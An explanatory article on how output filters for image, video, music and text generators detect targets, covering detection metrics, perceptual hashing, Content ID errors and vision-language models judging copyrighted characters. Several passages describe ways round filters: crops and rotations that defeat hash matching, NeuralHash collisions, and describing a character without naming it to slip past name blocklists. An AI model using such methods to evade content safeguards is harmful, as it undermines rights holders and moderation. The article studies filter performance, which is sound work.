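# What makes some concepts easy to detect in generated outputs and others hard

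## How an output filter decides, and how its success is measured

An output filter automatically checks what a generative model produces before the user sees it. Companies that offer image, video, music and text generators use these filters to block sexual pictures, hateful messages, copies of protected works and the faces of real people, among other things. A filter's target is the content it has to find. Filters recognise some targets well, such as a famous cartoon character, and others badly, such as an artist's style, a type of place or a hateful allusion. Most of the terms for describing this difference come from signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with telling a signal from noise.

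### From the request to the picture

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model's safety tests, describes checks before and after an image is generated. First, a language model reads the user's prompt and refuses it if it breaks OpenAI's policy. If the user has uploaded a picture to edit, a monitor trained to reason about content policies checks that too. After the generator produces an image, the same monitor examines it and blocks it if necessary. OpenAI follows the same order for its video generator, Sora 2, and also checks frames and audio transcripts.

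Human reviewers see only a small part of the traffic. OpenAI uses both reviewers and automated systems to look for patterns of biological misuse, and sometimes suspends the accounts involved. For the videos people share on Sora, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes human review "focused on the highest-impact harms".

### Three kinds of output check

The simplest check compares a new output with a reference set of known examples of the target. Software first converts each file to a compact form. This may be a perceptual hash, a code that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the file, or an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar images, sounds or texts lie close together. The filter then blocks any output that is closer to a stored example than a fixed limit. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes a similar check that compared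 uploads with known child sexual abuse material, using a tool from the child-protection organisation Thorn. OpenAI added a classifier for material that nobody had yet catalogued. For outputs, Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, a reference page for programmers, lists possible "recitation from a source" as one reason for withholding an image. This suggests a copy check, although Google does not describe the method there.

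A trained classifier can also recognise examples that are not in any store. Engineers collect thousands of items, label each one safe or unsafe, and train a model until its scores agree with the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the written policy. It infers the rule from how the unsafe examples resemble each other and differ from the safe ones. These classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but a new rule requires retraining.

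An operator can write the rule directly into the prompt of a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers questions about them in words. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), a Sony AI study of fourteen image generators, used a VLM to judge its test images. The prompt asked whether a picture contained any known character, celebrity or logo. The VLM had to give a name if it answered yes, and to answer no if the figure was too generic to name. Under that rule, it should flag Superman but not an anonymous hero in a red cape.

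OpenAI's output monitor also reasons from written policies. This approach is flexible but takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of its total compute to safety reasoning. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than reasoning from the policy. For biology and self-harm, it combines the two methods. A small, fast classifier flags anything that might be relevant, and the reasoning model reviews only what was flagged.

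Each kind of check can produce a number. Matching gives a distance and a classifier gives a score. A VLM answers yes or no, but it assigns a probability to each possible next word before it writes one, so software can compare the probabilities of "unsafe" and "safe". *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study of text filters by researchers at Apple, found that this method worked much better than asking the model to state its confidence. On several test sets, stated confidence caught no harmful items when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless items.

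The operator then chooses a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks or flags an output. Lowering the threshold catches more true instances but also more harmless outputs.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

Recall is the share of instances of the target that the filter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that contain the target.

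A classifier from the first version of Sora shows how recall, false-positive rate and precision are related. It screened uploads, but the measures are calculated the same way for outputs. OpenAI wanted to reject realistic pictures of children and tested the classifier on 4,974 images, of which 1,589 were such pictures. The classifier flagged 1,555 of them, a recall of 97.9%. It also flagged 366 of the other 3,385 images, a false-positive rate of 10.8%. Its precision was 81%, the share of the 1,921 flagged images that were realistic pictures of children.

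Most of the false alarms, 323 of the 366, showed fictitious children in images such as cartoons and sketches, which OpenAI's policy allowed as long as they were not sexual. Under a stricter policy that also covered drawings, those 323 flags would count as correct. The same classifier would then have a precision of about 98%, up from before, and a lower recall of about 71%, because both are measured against a particular policy.

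All three figures also change with the threshold. AUROC, a common measure, does not. It is the chance that a random true instance scores above a random harmless output. *Ready to ROC?* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken, 2025), a tutorial for psychologists, explains that a value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. It is convenient for comparing detectors, but it covers the whole curve, including thresholds that no commercial service could use because the filter would block a third or a half of all harmless pictures.

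### Separation

A simple model connects AUROC with what a filter achieves at a threshold that an operator could live with. Let the scores of harmless outputs follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and let the scores of true instances follow another of the same width, further up the scale. The separation, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in units of the standard deviation, the usual measure of a curve's width. Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, give the two formulas that matter here:

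recall = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + d′)

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. To let 99% of harmless outputs through, the threshold must be Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 standard deviations above their average. The average true instance is d′ standard deviations above the harmless average, so it is d′ − 2.33 above the threshold. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is therefore Φ(d′ − 2.33).

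AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn true instance scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless output. Its formula comes from subtracting the second score from the first. The difference averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two scores add.

| Separation d′ | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
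| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

These invented cases show how misleading AUROC can be. With d′ = 4, the filter catches about 95% of violations. With d′ = 1.2, it still ranks a violation above a harmless output four times in five, yet it misses 87% of violations. Even with an AUROC of 0.92, the filter misses most violations.

Chegini and colleagues trained a language model to reason about a text before labelling it safe or unsafe. At the default threshold, it labelled 80.6% of texts correctly. It caught 76.9% of unsafe texts (its recall) and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they tightened the threshold to allow only 1% false alarms, recall dropped to 13.8%. Without the reasoning step, recall at the same false-alarm rate was 40.0%.

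The drop is steeper than the model of two normal curves predicts. A recall of 76.9% with 15.3% false alarms implies a d′ of about 1.8, which should give a recall of nearly 30% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over several test sets. But Chegini and colleagues also attribute the drop to reasoning, which pushed most scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. The model's mistakes scored as high as its correct answers, so no threshold could separate them. In one case, the estimated chance that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning.

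Assuming that both groups of scores have the same spread is another simplification. As Riesthuis and colleagues note, the curve becomes lopsided when the spreads differ. This matters for a target with a large within-class spread, whose true instances differ a great deal from one another. If the target's scores still average four harmless standard deviations above the harmless mean but scatter twice as widely as the harmless scores, recall at 1% false positives falls from 95% to about 80%.

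### Rare violations

Most users of a generator ask for nothing forbidden, so even a filter with a 1% false-positive rate can flag more harmless outputs than violations. If 100 of 100,000 outputs are violations, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 95 of them, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless outputs. Only about 9% of the 1,094 flagged outputs are violations.

A rate of one in 1,000 is plausible. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, though a social network that removes such material differs from a generator. Meta also reported that about 91% of its enforcement on Facebook, across all kinds of violation, was correct. If one output in 1,000 were a violation, a single filter with 95% recall would reach 91% precision only if it wrongly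 flagged no more than about one in 10,000 harmless outputs, which requires a d′ of about 5.4.

An easier way to get there is to run a second check on whatever the first one flags. If the second check also had 95% recall and 1% false positives, and its errors were independent of the first check's, precision would rise from 9% to about 90%, while overall recall would fall to 90%. In practice the errors are likely to overlap, because a near miss, a harmless output that resembles the target, can fool both checks for the same reason.

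Test sets usually contain a far higher share of violations than real traffic does, which inflates measured precision. Almost a third of the pictures in OpenAI's test of the Sora classifier were of realistic children, and precision was 81%. With the same error rates, precision would be below 1% if only one picture in 1,000 were of a realistic child. Screening for rare cancers has the same problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) warns that a low false-positive rate can still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms, and that AUROC does not reveal this.

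### What it can mean that a filter misses something

When people say that a filter misses X, they often mean that the detector cannot tell X apart from harmless outputs (d′ is small). Moving the threshold then only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and the operator needs a better detector or more informative examples.

A filter may let a concept through because the operator never set it to block that concept. Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini's image generation describes a celebrity filter that detects photorealistic depictions, so a caricature of a film star that gets through isn't evidence of poor face recognition. The choice of threshold is also partly a matter of policy. Even with an excellent detector (d′ = 4), an operator who tolerates only one false alarm in 10,000 harmless outputs, to avoid blocking harmless users, will catch just 61% of violations.

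The generator may also have drawn X so weakly that the filter had little to detect. A tester who requests a character 100 times, receives 100 pictures and records 100 misses is assuming that the character appears in every picture.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how much the generator matters. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images and had an automated grader judge every result ten times. In standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images (22.0%) violated policy, and the prompt and image filters together would have caught 96.1% of them. In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws, the filters would have caught only 87.5% of violations. Yet the share of safe outcomes was practically the same, at 99.1% in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures,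 so only 6.7% of its images violated policy before filtering.

The balance between generator and filter also varies by target. In OpenAI's tests of the main Images 2.5 model, violating images reached the user for 0.52% of prompts about sexual content and 0.36% of prompts about hate. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of the prompts about sexual content but only 11.9% of those about hate, for which the system returned a safe picture 87.7% of the time. The low rate of violating images for hate is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter recognises hateful images.

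Outside testers must judge from the images alone whether the target is present, and their tools make mistakes too. The VLM that Hoag and colleagues used as a judge, the best of the fourteen they tried, agreed with human labels on 67.7% of 14,809 images.

### Why refusals do not reveal which filter acted

Refusals are easier to observe than misses but harder to interpret. Hoag and colleagues sent 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and logos to each generator and recorded how often it refused and how often it returned a picture in which the judge recognised protected material. When a commercial service refused, it returned an error code that mentioned only content moderation. The user could not tell whether the requested name was on a blocklist, a classifier had flagged the prompt, or the service had drawn the picture and then suppressed it.

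Testers can narrow down what causes a refusal by changing the prompt. Three of the services, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused around 80% of prompts that named the character, person or brand, and considerably fewer of those that only described its appearance. A blocklist of names cannot explain the refusals of prompts that didn't include the name. Hoag and colleagues took the pattern as a sign that these companies combine blocklists with image classifiers, but a prompt filter that recognizes descriptions could also produce some of it.

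Some services report whether the prompt or the output was blocked. Google Cloud lists separate codes for hateful prompts and hateful images, and does the same for celebrities, violence and sexual content. It also warns that the generator itself may refuse and return a written explanation with an ordinary completion code. A tester who counts only error codes will miss these refusals.

Even a perfect record of where each block happened would understate what an output filter can do, because the prompt filter acts first. OpenAI found that, of 685 violating images from the standard mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the prompt filter would have stopped 529 and the image filter 598, with 469 caught by both. In a live service, the prompt filter would stop those 469 requests first, so the record would show the image filter blocking only the other 129, fewer than a quarter of the images it could recognise.

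## Copies of known images and recordings

Copies of files already on record are the easiest targets for a filter to detect. A re-uploaded photograph or album track differs from the stored file only through compression, resizing or light editing. Cryptographic hashes such as MD5 still miss these copies, because saving a JPEG as a PNG rewrites the file and produces an unrelated hash. A perceptual hash barely changes, because it is computed from the picture as it appears on screen.

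Facebook, now Meta, released a perceptual hash called PDQ as free software in 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) explains that PDQ draws heavily on an older hash, pHash, and that companies can exchange hashes without exchanging the pictures. This matters most for child abuse images, which companies cannot freely share.

### From a picture to 256 bits

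PDQ first shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels and keeps only its brightness. A smoothing filter then averages neighbouring pixels and reduces the picture to a 64 by 64 grid. This removes most of the fine detail, and with it most of what recompression alters.

PDQ then applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, to describe the grid as a sum of wave patterns. Some patterns are broad, such as a gradual change from a dark left side to a light right side, and others have many narrow bands. PDQ keeps a block of 16 by 16 broad patterns and records how strongly each one is present in the picture. It then writes a 1 for each of these 256 strengths that is above their median and a 0 for the rest.

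To compare two pictures, software counts the positions at which their hashes differ, called the Hamming distance. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of the 256 positions. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) counted two pictures as a match if their hashes differed in 30 positions or fewer, the limit that PDQ's developers recommend.

Suppose a shortened version uses 16 bits, and the strengths for a stored picture are 42, −17, 8, −3, 25, 6, −9, 1, −30, 12, −5, 3, 0, −12, 19 and −1. The median is 0.5, so the eight values above it become 1s and the rest become 0s. Someone then saves the picture again at lower quality, which shifts every value slightly. Only the two values closest to the median, 1 and 0, switch sides of it, so two bits flip.

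| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from the stored picture |
|---|---|---|
| Stored picture | 1010 1101 0101 0010 | 0 |
| Recompressed copy | 1010 1100 0101 1010 | 2 |
| Unrelated picture | 0110 1001 1100 1001 | 8 |

PDQ's limit of 30 differing bits in 256 is about 12%, or roughly two bits in 16, so the recompressed copy counts as a match. The unrelated picture differs in half of its bits, as two series of coin tosses would on average.

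If the 256 bits in the hashes of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, the distances between hashes would average 128 with a standard deviation of 8, and the limit of 30 would lie about 12 standard deviations below the average. In the earlier examples, a separation of 4 was enough for a very good filter. Real pictures are less random than coin tosses because many share a layout, such as a head and shoulders against a plain wall. Dalins and colleagues found that some bits were biased towards 1 or 0 within a collection of similar material. Nearly blank pictures also give unreliable hashes, so PDQ attaches a quality score that lets an operator ignore them.

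### Which edits break the match

Dalins and colleagues at the Australian Federal Police and Monash University tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten child exploitation investigations. They altered each image in several ways and compared its new hash with the original's.

Changing the file format made almost no difference. About 95% of the converted images kept the same hash, and 99.96% stayed within the limit. Shrinking an image until its longer side measured 256 pixels had nearly as little effect. At 64 pixels, PDQ still recognised most images but missed many, and at 32 pixels the images had too little detail left to hash reliably. Adding a line of text in the corner usually changed fewer than 20 bits of the hash.

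PDQ did far worse on images with a large opaque logo in the corner, missing just over half of them. Cropping had an even larger effect. Removing less than 5% of an image pushed the hash distance past the matching limit, and after a crop of around 20% the hash was almost as far from the original hash as a random one. Rotation by more than about five degrees had a similar effect.

These results occur because each wave pattern spans the whole frame, so each bit depends on the whole picture. After a crop, the software stretches what remains to fill the grid, which shifts every object relative to every wave. A person hardly notices the change, but many of the wave strengths cross the median.

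PDQ can also produce extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions of a picture. Even with these, the closest hash of a cropped image was about 57 bits away on average. An operator would have to raise the limit to nearly 60 to benefit from the extra hashes, which would slow searches and produce more false matches. Dalins and colleagues suggest treating cropping and rotation as deliberate attempts to avoid detection. That seems too strict, since people often trim screenshots for innocent reasons, and the filter has to find the copy in either case.

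Facebook's companion tool for video, TMK+PDQF, combines a version of PDQ with information about how the frames change over time. It matched every video whose bitrate had changed, but was unlikely to match one that had lost more than 20% of its picture area. Adding a five-second title screen at the start also sharply reduced matches, even though the original footage was intact.

### PhotoDNA, NeuralHash, SSCD and audio fingerprints

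Facebook's documentation places matching methods on a scale from exact hashes such as MD5 to machine-learning methods, with PDQ and Microsoft's PhotoDNA in between. *Similarity at scale*, by the technology cooperative Hypha, reproduces this scale. Methods closer to the machine-learning end tolerate more edits but need more computation. PDQ needs little computation, and Dalins and colleagues could use it to hash most images in under a tenth of a second on a laptop.

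PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, is the established tool for finding known child abuse images. It divides a small greyscale version of the picture into a grid and records how brightness changes within each cell. Dalins and colleagues call it "unquestionably effective within child protection". Microsoft licenses it free of charge, mostly to organisations that deal with such material.

Apple's NeuralHash, announced in 2021 as part of a plan to check photos being uploaded to iCloud, uses a neural network trained to give a picture and its altered versions the same 96-bit hash. Programmers soon extracted the network from Apple's software and used it to create unrelated pictures with identical hashes. Apple abandoned the plan the following year. Training can make a hash tolerate edits that defeat a fixed formula, but anyone who obtains the network can also calculate which pixels to change to fool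 it.

SSCD (self-supervised copy detection) replaces the short code with an embedding of several hundred numbers, which a neural network computes from each picture. Pizzi and colleagues at Meta introduced it in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). The network is trained on pictures and altered versions of them, which may be cropped, blurred, covered with text or blended with another picture. It learns to place the embeddings of these versions close together and to push those of all other pictures away. The training therefore includes heavy crops, which PDQ cannot handle. SSCD's developers suggest a similarity threshold of 0.75, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. At that threshold, about 90% of flagged pairs in their test collection were real copies. Precision would be lower in traffic with fewer copies.

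Audio fingerprints work well on short excerpts, the equivalent of cropped images. The method made famous by the song recognition app Shazam computes which frequencies are loud at each moment and keeps only the strongest peaks. It combines neighbouring peaks into codes, each made of two frequencies and the time between them. A clip matches a stored song if many of its codes also occur in the song, in the same order and at the same intervals. Each code covers only a moment, so a few seconds from the middle of a track can be enough, and background noise does little harm as long as some peaks survive. In a 2007 study for Google, Weinstein and Moreno used a different technique, which learned its own inventory of musical sounds, and correctly identified more than 99% of recordings from a library of about 15,000 songs.

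A new performance of the same song has different peaks, even if the singer follows the score exactly. To find cover versions, software has to compare melodies, which is a harder problem.

### Why a new picture has no stored copy

All these methods identify a particular picture or recording, whereas a generator usually produces a new one. If a user asks twice for a black cat on a red sofa, the cat's pose and the lighting will differ between the two images. Their PDQ hashes may be about as far apart as those of two unrelated pictures.

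Raising the number of bits by which two hashes may differ cannot make PDQ detect cats in general, because at a limit of 128 bits it would match any stored picture with about half of all pictures. Storing more cat pictures helps very little, since each one matches only itself and its close copies. No single file's hash can represent a cartoon character, an artist's style or a type of place.

SSCD has the same limit by design. It is trained to treat two different photographs of the same cat as a non-match, because a copy detector that matched images by subject would falsely flag every new photograph of the Eiffel Tower. Getting better at telling copies from look-alikes makes a tool less useful for finding new pictures of the same subject.

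Matching against known files is still useful for moderating generators and their outputs. A picture that a user uploads for editing may be a known file, so OpenAI compared Sora uploads with known child abuse material. A generated picture also becomes a known file once somebody has identified it as forbidden. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an AI-made explicit image of an Indian public figure on Instagram. Meta automatically closed a user's report after 48 hours without reviewing it, and then closed the appeal too. After the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took up the case, Meta removed the image and added it to a bank of hashes so that software could remove further copies. Meta also disabled the account, but someone else could still have generated a new explicit image of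 the same woman, and the bank would not have recognised it. Only a classifier trained on sexual images in general might detect such new images.

Generators also sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues looked for such memorised pictures in Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. They generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures. Among the 175 million results, they found near-copies of 109 training pictures. A filter that compares outputs with the training set could block these copies, since the originals are stored there.

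How often such a filter would act depends on how it defines a copy. Somepalli and colleagues, in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), used SSCD to compare Stable Diffusion's outputs with 12 million training pictures. About 1.9% of outputs scored above 0.5, a looser threshold than SSCD's developers suggest. These included outputs that repeated only part of a training picture, such as the background or a central object. Both studies tested early versions of one model, so their rates are weak evidence about current generators.

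### When the stored example is wrong

Matching software can correctly identify a copy of a banked image even when the image breaks no rule. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that turned the national police crest into a scene of three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because it matched a picture in a bank for criminal organisations. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the error to a human reviewer who had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before a picture entered this type of bank, but this did not prevent the mistake.

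The software then removed the cartoon wherever it appeared. Of the users affected, 215 appealed and 210 won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank. The appeals had triggered an alert to its engineers, but nobody had acted on it when the Board raised the case a month later. Meta eventually reversed all the removals, including those of users who had lost their appeals or never made one. It barred the Board from publishing how many there were.

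As far as anyone knows, the hash Meta used, whether PDQ or another, worked correctly. It may have found copies of this cartoon with near-perfect recall and precision. But none of the images matched to that stored example violated the policy on criminal organisations, so its precision against the policy was zero. A better hash would have made matters worse by finding more copies.

Meta monitored individual banks but had no figures that would have revealed such problems across a whole policy. The Oversight Board asked it to publish error rates for each policy. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told the Board that outsiders know little about the banks. CDT (2022) could not tell whether Meta's bank also contained hashes from a database of terrorist content that several companies share. Companies that share hashes can also share mistakes. In *Oversight Board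 Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta later reported early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find wrongly banked pictures.

YouTube's Content ID has the same weakness on a larger scale. Rights holders supply reference recordings, and the system fingerprints every upload and looks for a match. If it finds one, it applies the action the rights holder has chosen, usually to collect the advertising money. In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested the system by uploading several thousand videos that only they could see. Content ID claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed.

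Bechtold and colleagues describe the technology as advanced and blame the false claims largely on copyright trolls, people who claim works they do not own. They trace the imbalance between major and independent labels mainly to YouTube's rules about who may use Content ID. A fingerprint cannot match a song that nobody has supplied, so the 45% of missed videos does not measure how well the fingerprints work. A troll who registers a public-domain recording can make an unjustified claim even when the match is technically correct.

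Disputes reveal only some of these errors. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of Content ID claims in the second half of 2023, and more than 65% of those disputes succeeded. An uploader whose video stays online may not bother to dispute a claim over a few cents of lost advertising revenue.

Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) reports that in early 2026 someone used the Content ID access of Vydia, a music distributor, to claim YouTube videos by Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina. The songs in them had been in the public domain for more than a century.

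### The claim on "Bre Petrunko"

A better-known case from October 2026 looks similar but probably belongs in a different category. Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician, had recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic. Her YouTube video had about 125,000 views when Media Nov Records claimed the copyright and YouTube took it down. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that YouTube rejected both of her formal objections and told her to contact the copyright holder, meaning Media Nov. The company did not answer her.

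The details point to a takedown notice, a legal demand to remove a video, rather than a Content ID match. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), a removal request takes the video down and puts a strike on the channel, and the uploader can respond with a counter-notification. A Content ID claim usually leaves the video online and leads to a dispute over money. Shokin lost her video, received a strike and filed two counter-notifications. TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) reports that Media Nov withdrew what it called a removal request after journalists contacted it. The video returned about a day later.

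Media Nov may still have found the video with its own matching software. Its website advertises AI recognition of music and automated takedowns, but the company would not say which work in its catalogue had led to the complaint. A sample could explain the complaint, though nobody has shown that it does. Shokin's voice had ended up in a commercial sample pack without her knowledge, and dozens of dance tracks used it. If Media Nov's catalogue contained one of those tracks, software could have correctly detected the same voice in both recordings and treated the original as the copy.

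Media Nov also defended itself by saying it held certain rights in "the relevant musical content", and referred to an arrangement of the song that the composer Philip Koutev had popularised in 1963. Someone can own a particular arrangement or recording of a traditional song even if nobody owns the song itself, and fingerprinting cannot determine who holds those rights.

The case is therefore poor evidence about the accuracy of YouTube's matching, but it shows how easily a false claim of ownership can remove a video. According to Novaknown, YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the removal requests sent through its public web form in 2025 to be likely false claims of ownership, more than ten times the rate of abuse for its other copyright tools.

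## Fictional characters

No single file can represent Pikachu, the small yellow creature from the Pokémon games, but every picture of it has the same few features: pointed ears with black tips, red cheeks and a tail shaped like a lightning bolt. An artist can change the pose, background and drawing technique, but changing the ears, cheeks and tail would make it a different character. Batman likewise keeps his pointed cowl, cape and bat emblem in comics, films and toys.

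Pikachu's parts are rare in other pictures, so each is strong evidence. Few yellow animals, for example, have red discs on their cheeks. A detector also has other clues if a hand hides the tail or the edge of the picture cuts off the ears. When clues are independent, their combined d′ is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. Suppose each of four independent parts separates Pikachu from ordinary pictures by d′ = 2. At a 1% false-positive rate, a filter that uses one part catches 37% of Pikachus, while a filter that combines all four has a d′ of 4 and catches 95%.

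Models also have many named examples to learn from. Image generators and VLMs train on captioned pictures from the web, and the shops, studios and fans who post pictures of Pikachu usually name it. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang et al., 2024) found signs of this link in LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web pictures that many developers have used to train generators. When a prompt left out a character's name, the words that most often appeared with that name in LAION were usually the best at making a generator draw the character.

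### Drawing Mario without naming him

Luxi He and colleagues built CopyCat, a test suite of 50 characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Disney, Nintendo and Toei Animation. When they gave the names to Playground v2.5, an open image generator, it drew about 30 of the 50 characters. Changing one random letter in each name reduced that number to 8, and changing three letters reduced it to one. If a tester counted the absent characters as misses by a filter, those misses would reflect the generator's failure to draw the characters, not the filter's failure to detect them.

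Descriptions of about 60 words that left out the character's name produced roughly 24 of the characters. Five keywords from LAION did nearly as well, and twenty did better. For Mario, the two words "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce him. DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator at the time, blocked prompts that named a character but still drew some characters from descriptions.

A blocklist of names therefore misses many prompts. A language model can catch some of them by reading the prompt for meaning. He and colleagues asked one whether a text resembled any copyrighted character. It flagged 93.7% of 200 character descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of 200 ordinary prompts. But a user who types "videogame, plumber" may just want a plumber, and blocking the request would be unfair if the generator would have drawn an original one. Checking the finished picture is therefore more reliable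 than checking the prompt.

He and colleagues judged the pictures by asking GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, whether it detected any copyrighted character and, if so, which one. Six of the researchers also labelled 200 generated pictures independently, and GPT-4V agreed with their majority verdict on 82.5%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65. Most pairs of human annotators scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so GPT-4V disagreed with people only slightly more than they disagreed with one another, and no detector could match all of them on pictures they labelled differently.

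The result held up fairly well on 50 more characters, including Shrek and Hello Kitty, with 80% accuracy. These characters are still very famous, so the test provides little evidence about minor ones.

Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. When He and colleagues named a particular character in the question, GPT-4V's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 69% on the original characters, and from 80% to 58.4% on the additional ones. The other two VLMs they tried, Claude Sonnet and LLaVA, also did worse. Naming a character probably makes the question a leading one, so a model is more inclined to identify any man with a moustache and a red cap as Mario. An operator with a list of protected characters may do better to ask an open question and then check the answer against the list.

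### The man in the red cap who is not Mario

An accuracy of 82.5% does not distinguish missed characters from false alarms. Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* They collected 200 generated pictures for each of five characters: Spider-Man, Batman, Iron Man, Superman and Mario. Some pictures showed the character, and the rest only resembled it.

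To make a near miss, the researchers described the character without naming it, for example as a masked vigilante in dark armour above a gothic city. They then entered the character's name as a negative prompt, which steers a generator away from a concept. The results included a muscular hero with a cape and an emblem who was not Superman, and a man with a moustache, hat, overalls and gloves who was not Mario. For 50 pictures that looked ambiguous, ten people who knew all five characters voted on whether the figure resembled the target, and the majority vote set the label.

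Xu and colleagues tested seven VLMs, first with a plain question and then with a few labelled examples in the prompt. Hoag and colleagues later summarised the results as recall above 0.8 and precision below 0.6. Precision was higher for Mario, reaching 0.82 with one model. This was partly because 64% of the Mario pictures really showed him, so a model that answered yes to every picture would have had a precision of 0.64.

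Claude 3.5, then Anthropic's leading model, came close to flagging every picture. It caught every true instance of all five characters, but without examples its precision was almost the same as the share of pictures that showed the character, as happens when a model flags nearly everything. The last column of the table is approximate because it is calculated from the rounded precision and recall figures that Xu and colleagues published.

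| Character | Pictures that show the character | Precision without examples | Precision with examples | Near misses flagged, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | 41% | 42% | 56% | about 55% |
| Batman | 51% | 51% | 57% | about 80% |
| Iron Man | 44% | 43% | 44% | nearly all |
| Superman | 53% | 55% | 56% | about 90% |
| Mario | 64% | 64% | 75% | about 60% |

At least one number in the study must be wrong. The study reports that GPT-4o caught every Batman with a precision of 0.37, but half the pictures show Batman, so catching them all would give a precision of at least 0.5. Still, the same tendency appears across all seven models, so a few faulty entries do not change the overall result.

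GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are old, and the best current models may be more discriminating. But the more recent Qwen3-VL models that Hoag and colleagues tested also reported characters too often.

### Why lookalikes set off the filter

Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to explain some of its false alarms. It cited the golden armour when it had wrongly detected Iron Man, the web-slinging pose for Spider-Man, and the muscles, cape and emblem for Superman. Xu and colleagues concluded that the models concentrate on single features and fail to judge the figure as a whole.

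The explanations are weak evidence for this, because the question asked for "a plausible reason" why the picture violated the character's rights. A model can supply such a reason whether or not that reason influenced its original answer. Another experiment, which is more informative, used separate software to remove the background around the figure. Precision hardly improved, so the background was apparently not the main source of confusion.

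Even the filter that adds up the evidence from all four of Pikachu's parts can make the same mistake. Measured in standard deviations, ordinary pictures score 0 on average and real Pikachus score 4, and a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary pictures. A harmless yellow creature with three of the four parts scores 3 on average. At that threshold, the filter would catch 95% of Pikachus, but it would also flag 75% of these lookalikes.

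To let 99% of the lookalikes through, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 5.33, and the filter would then catch only 9% of real Pikachus. A better filter would ignore the three shared parts and examine only the fourth. That would give a d′ of 2 and raise recall to 37%, still far below 95%. Xu and colleagues suggest training VLMs on near misses, which might teach them to use the part that differs.

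Sometimes one part of a character's design determines whether the law allows an image of it. He and colleagues give the example of Mickey Mouse, whose original version, from the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie*, had no white gloves. In 2024, when they wrote, that version was in the public domain in the United States, while the familiar one with gloves was still under copyright. A filter that recognised Mickey Mouse perfectly would have blocked both. OpenAI's Sora 2 has blocked some public-domain figures. Whether this is an error depends on whether the operator means to block the character or only infringing images.

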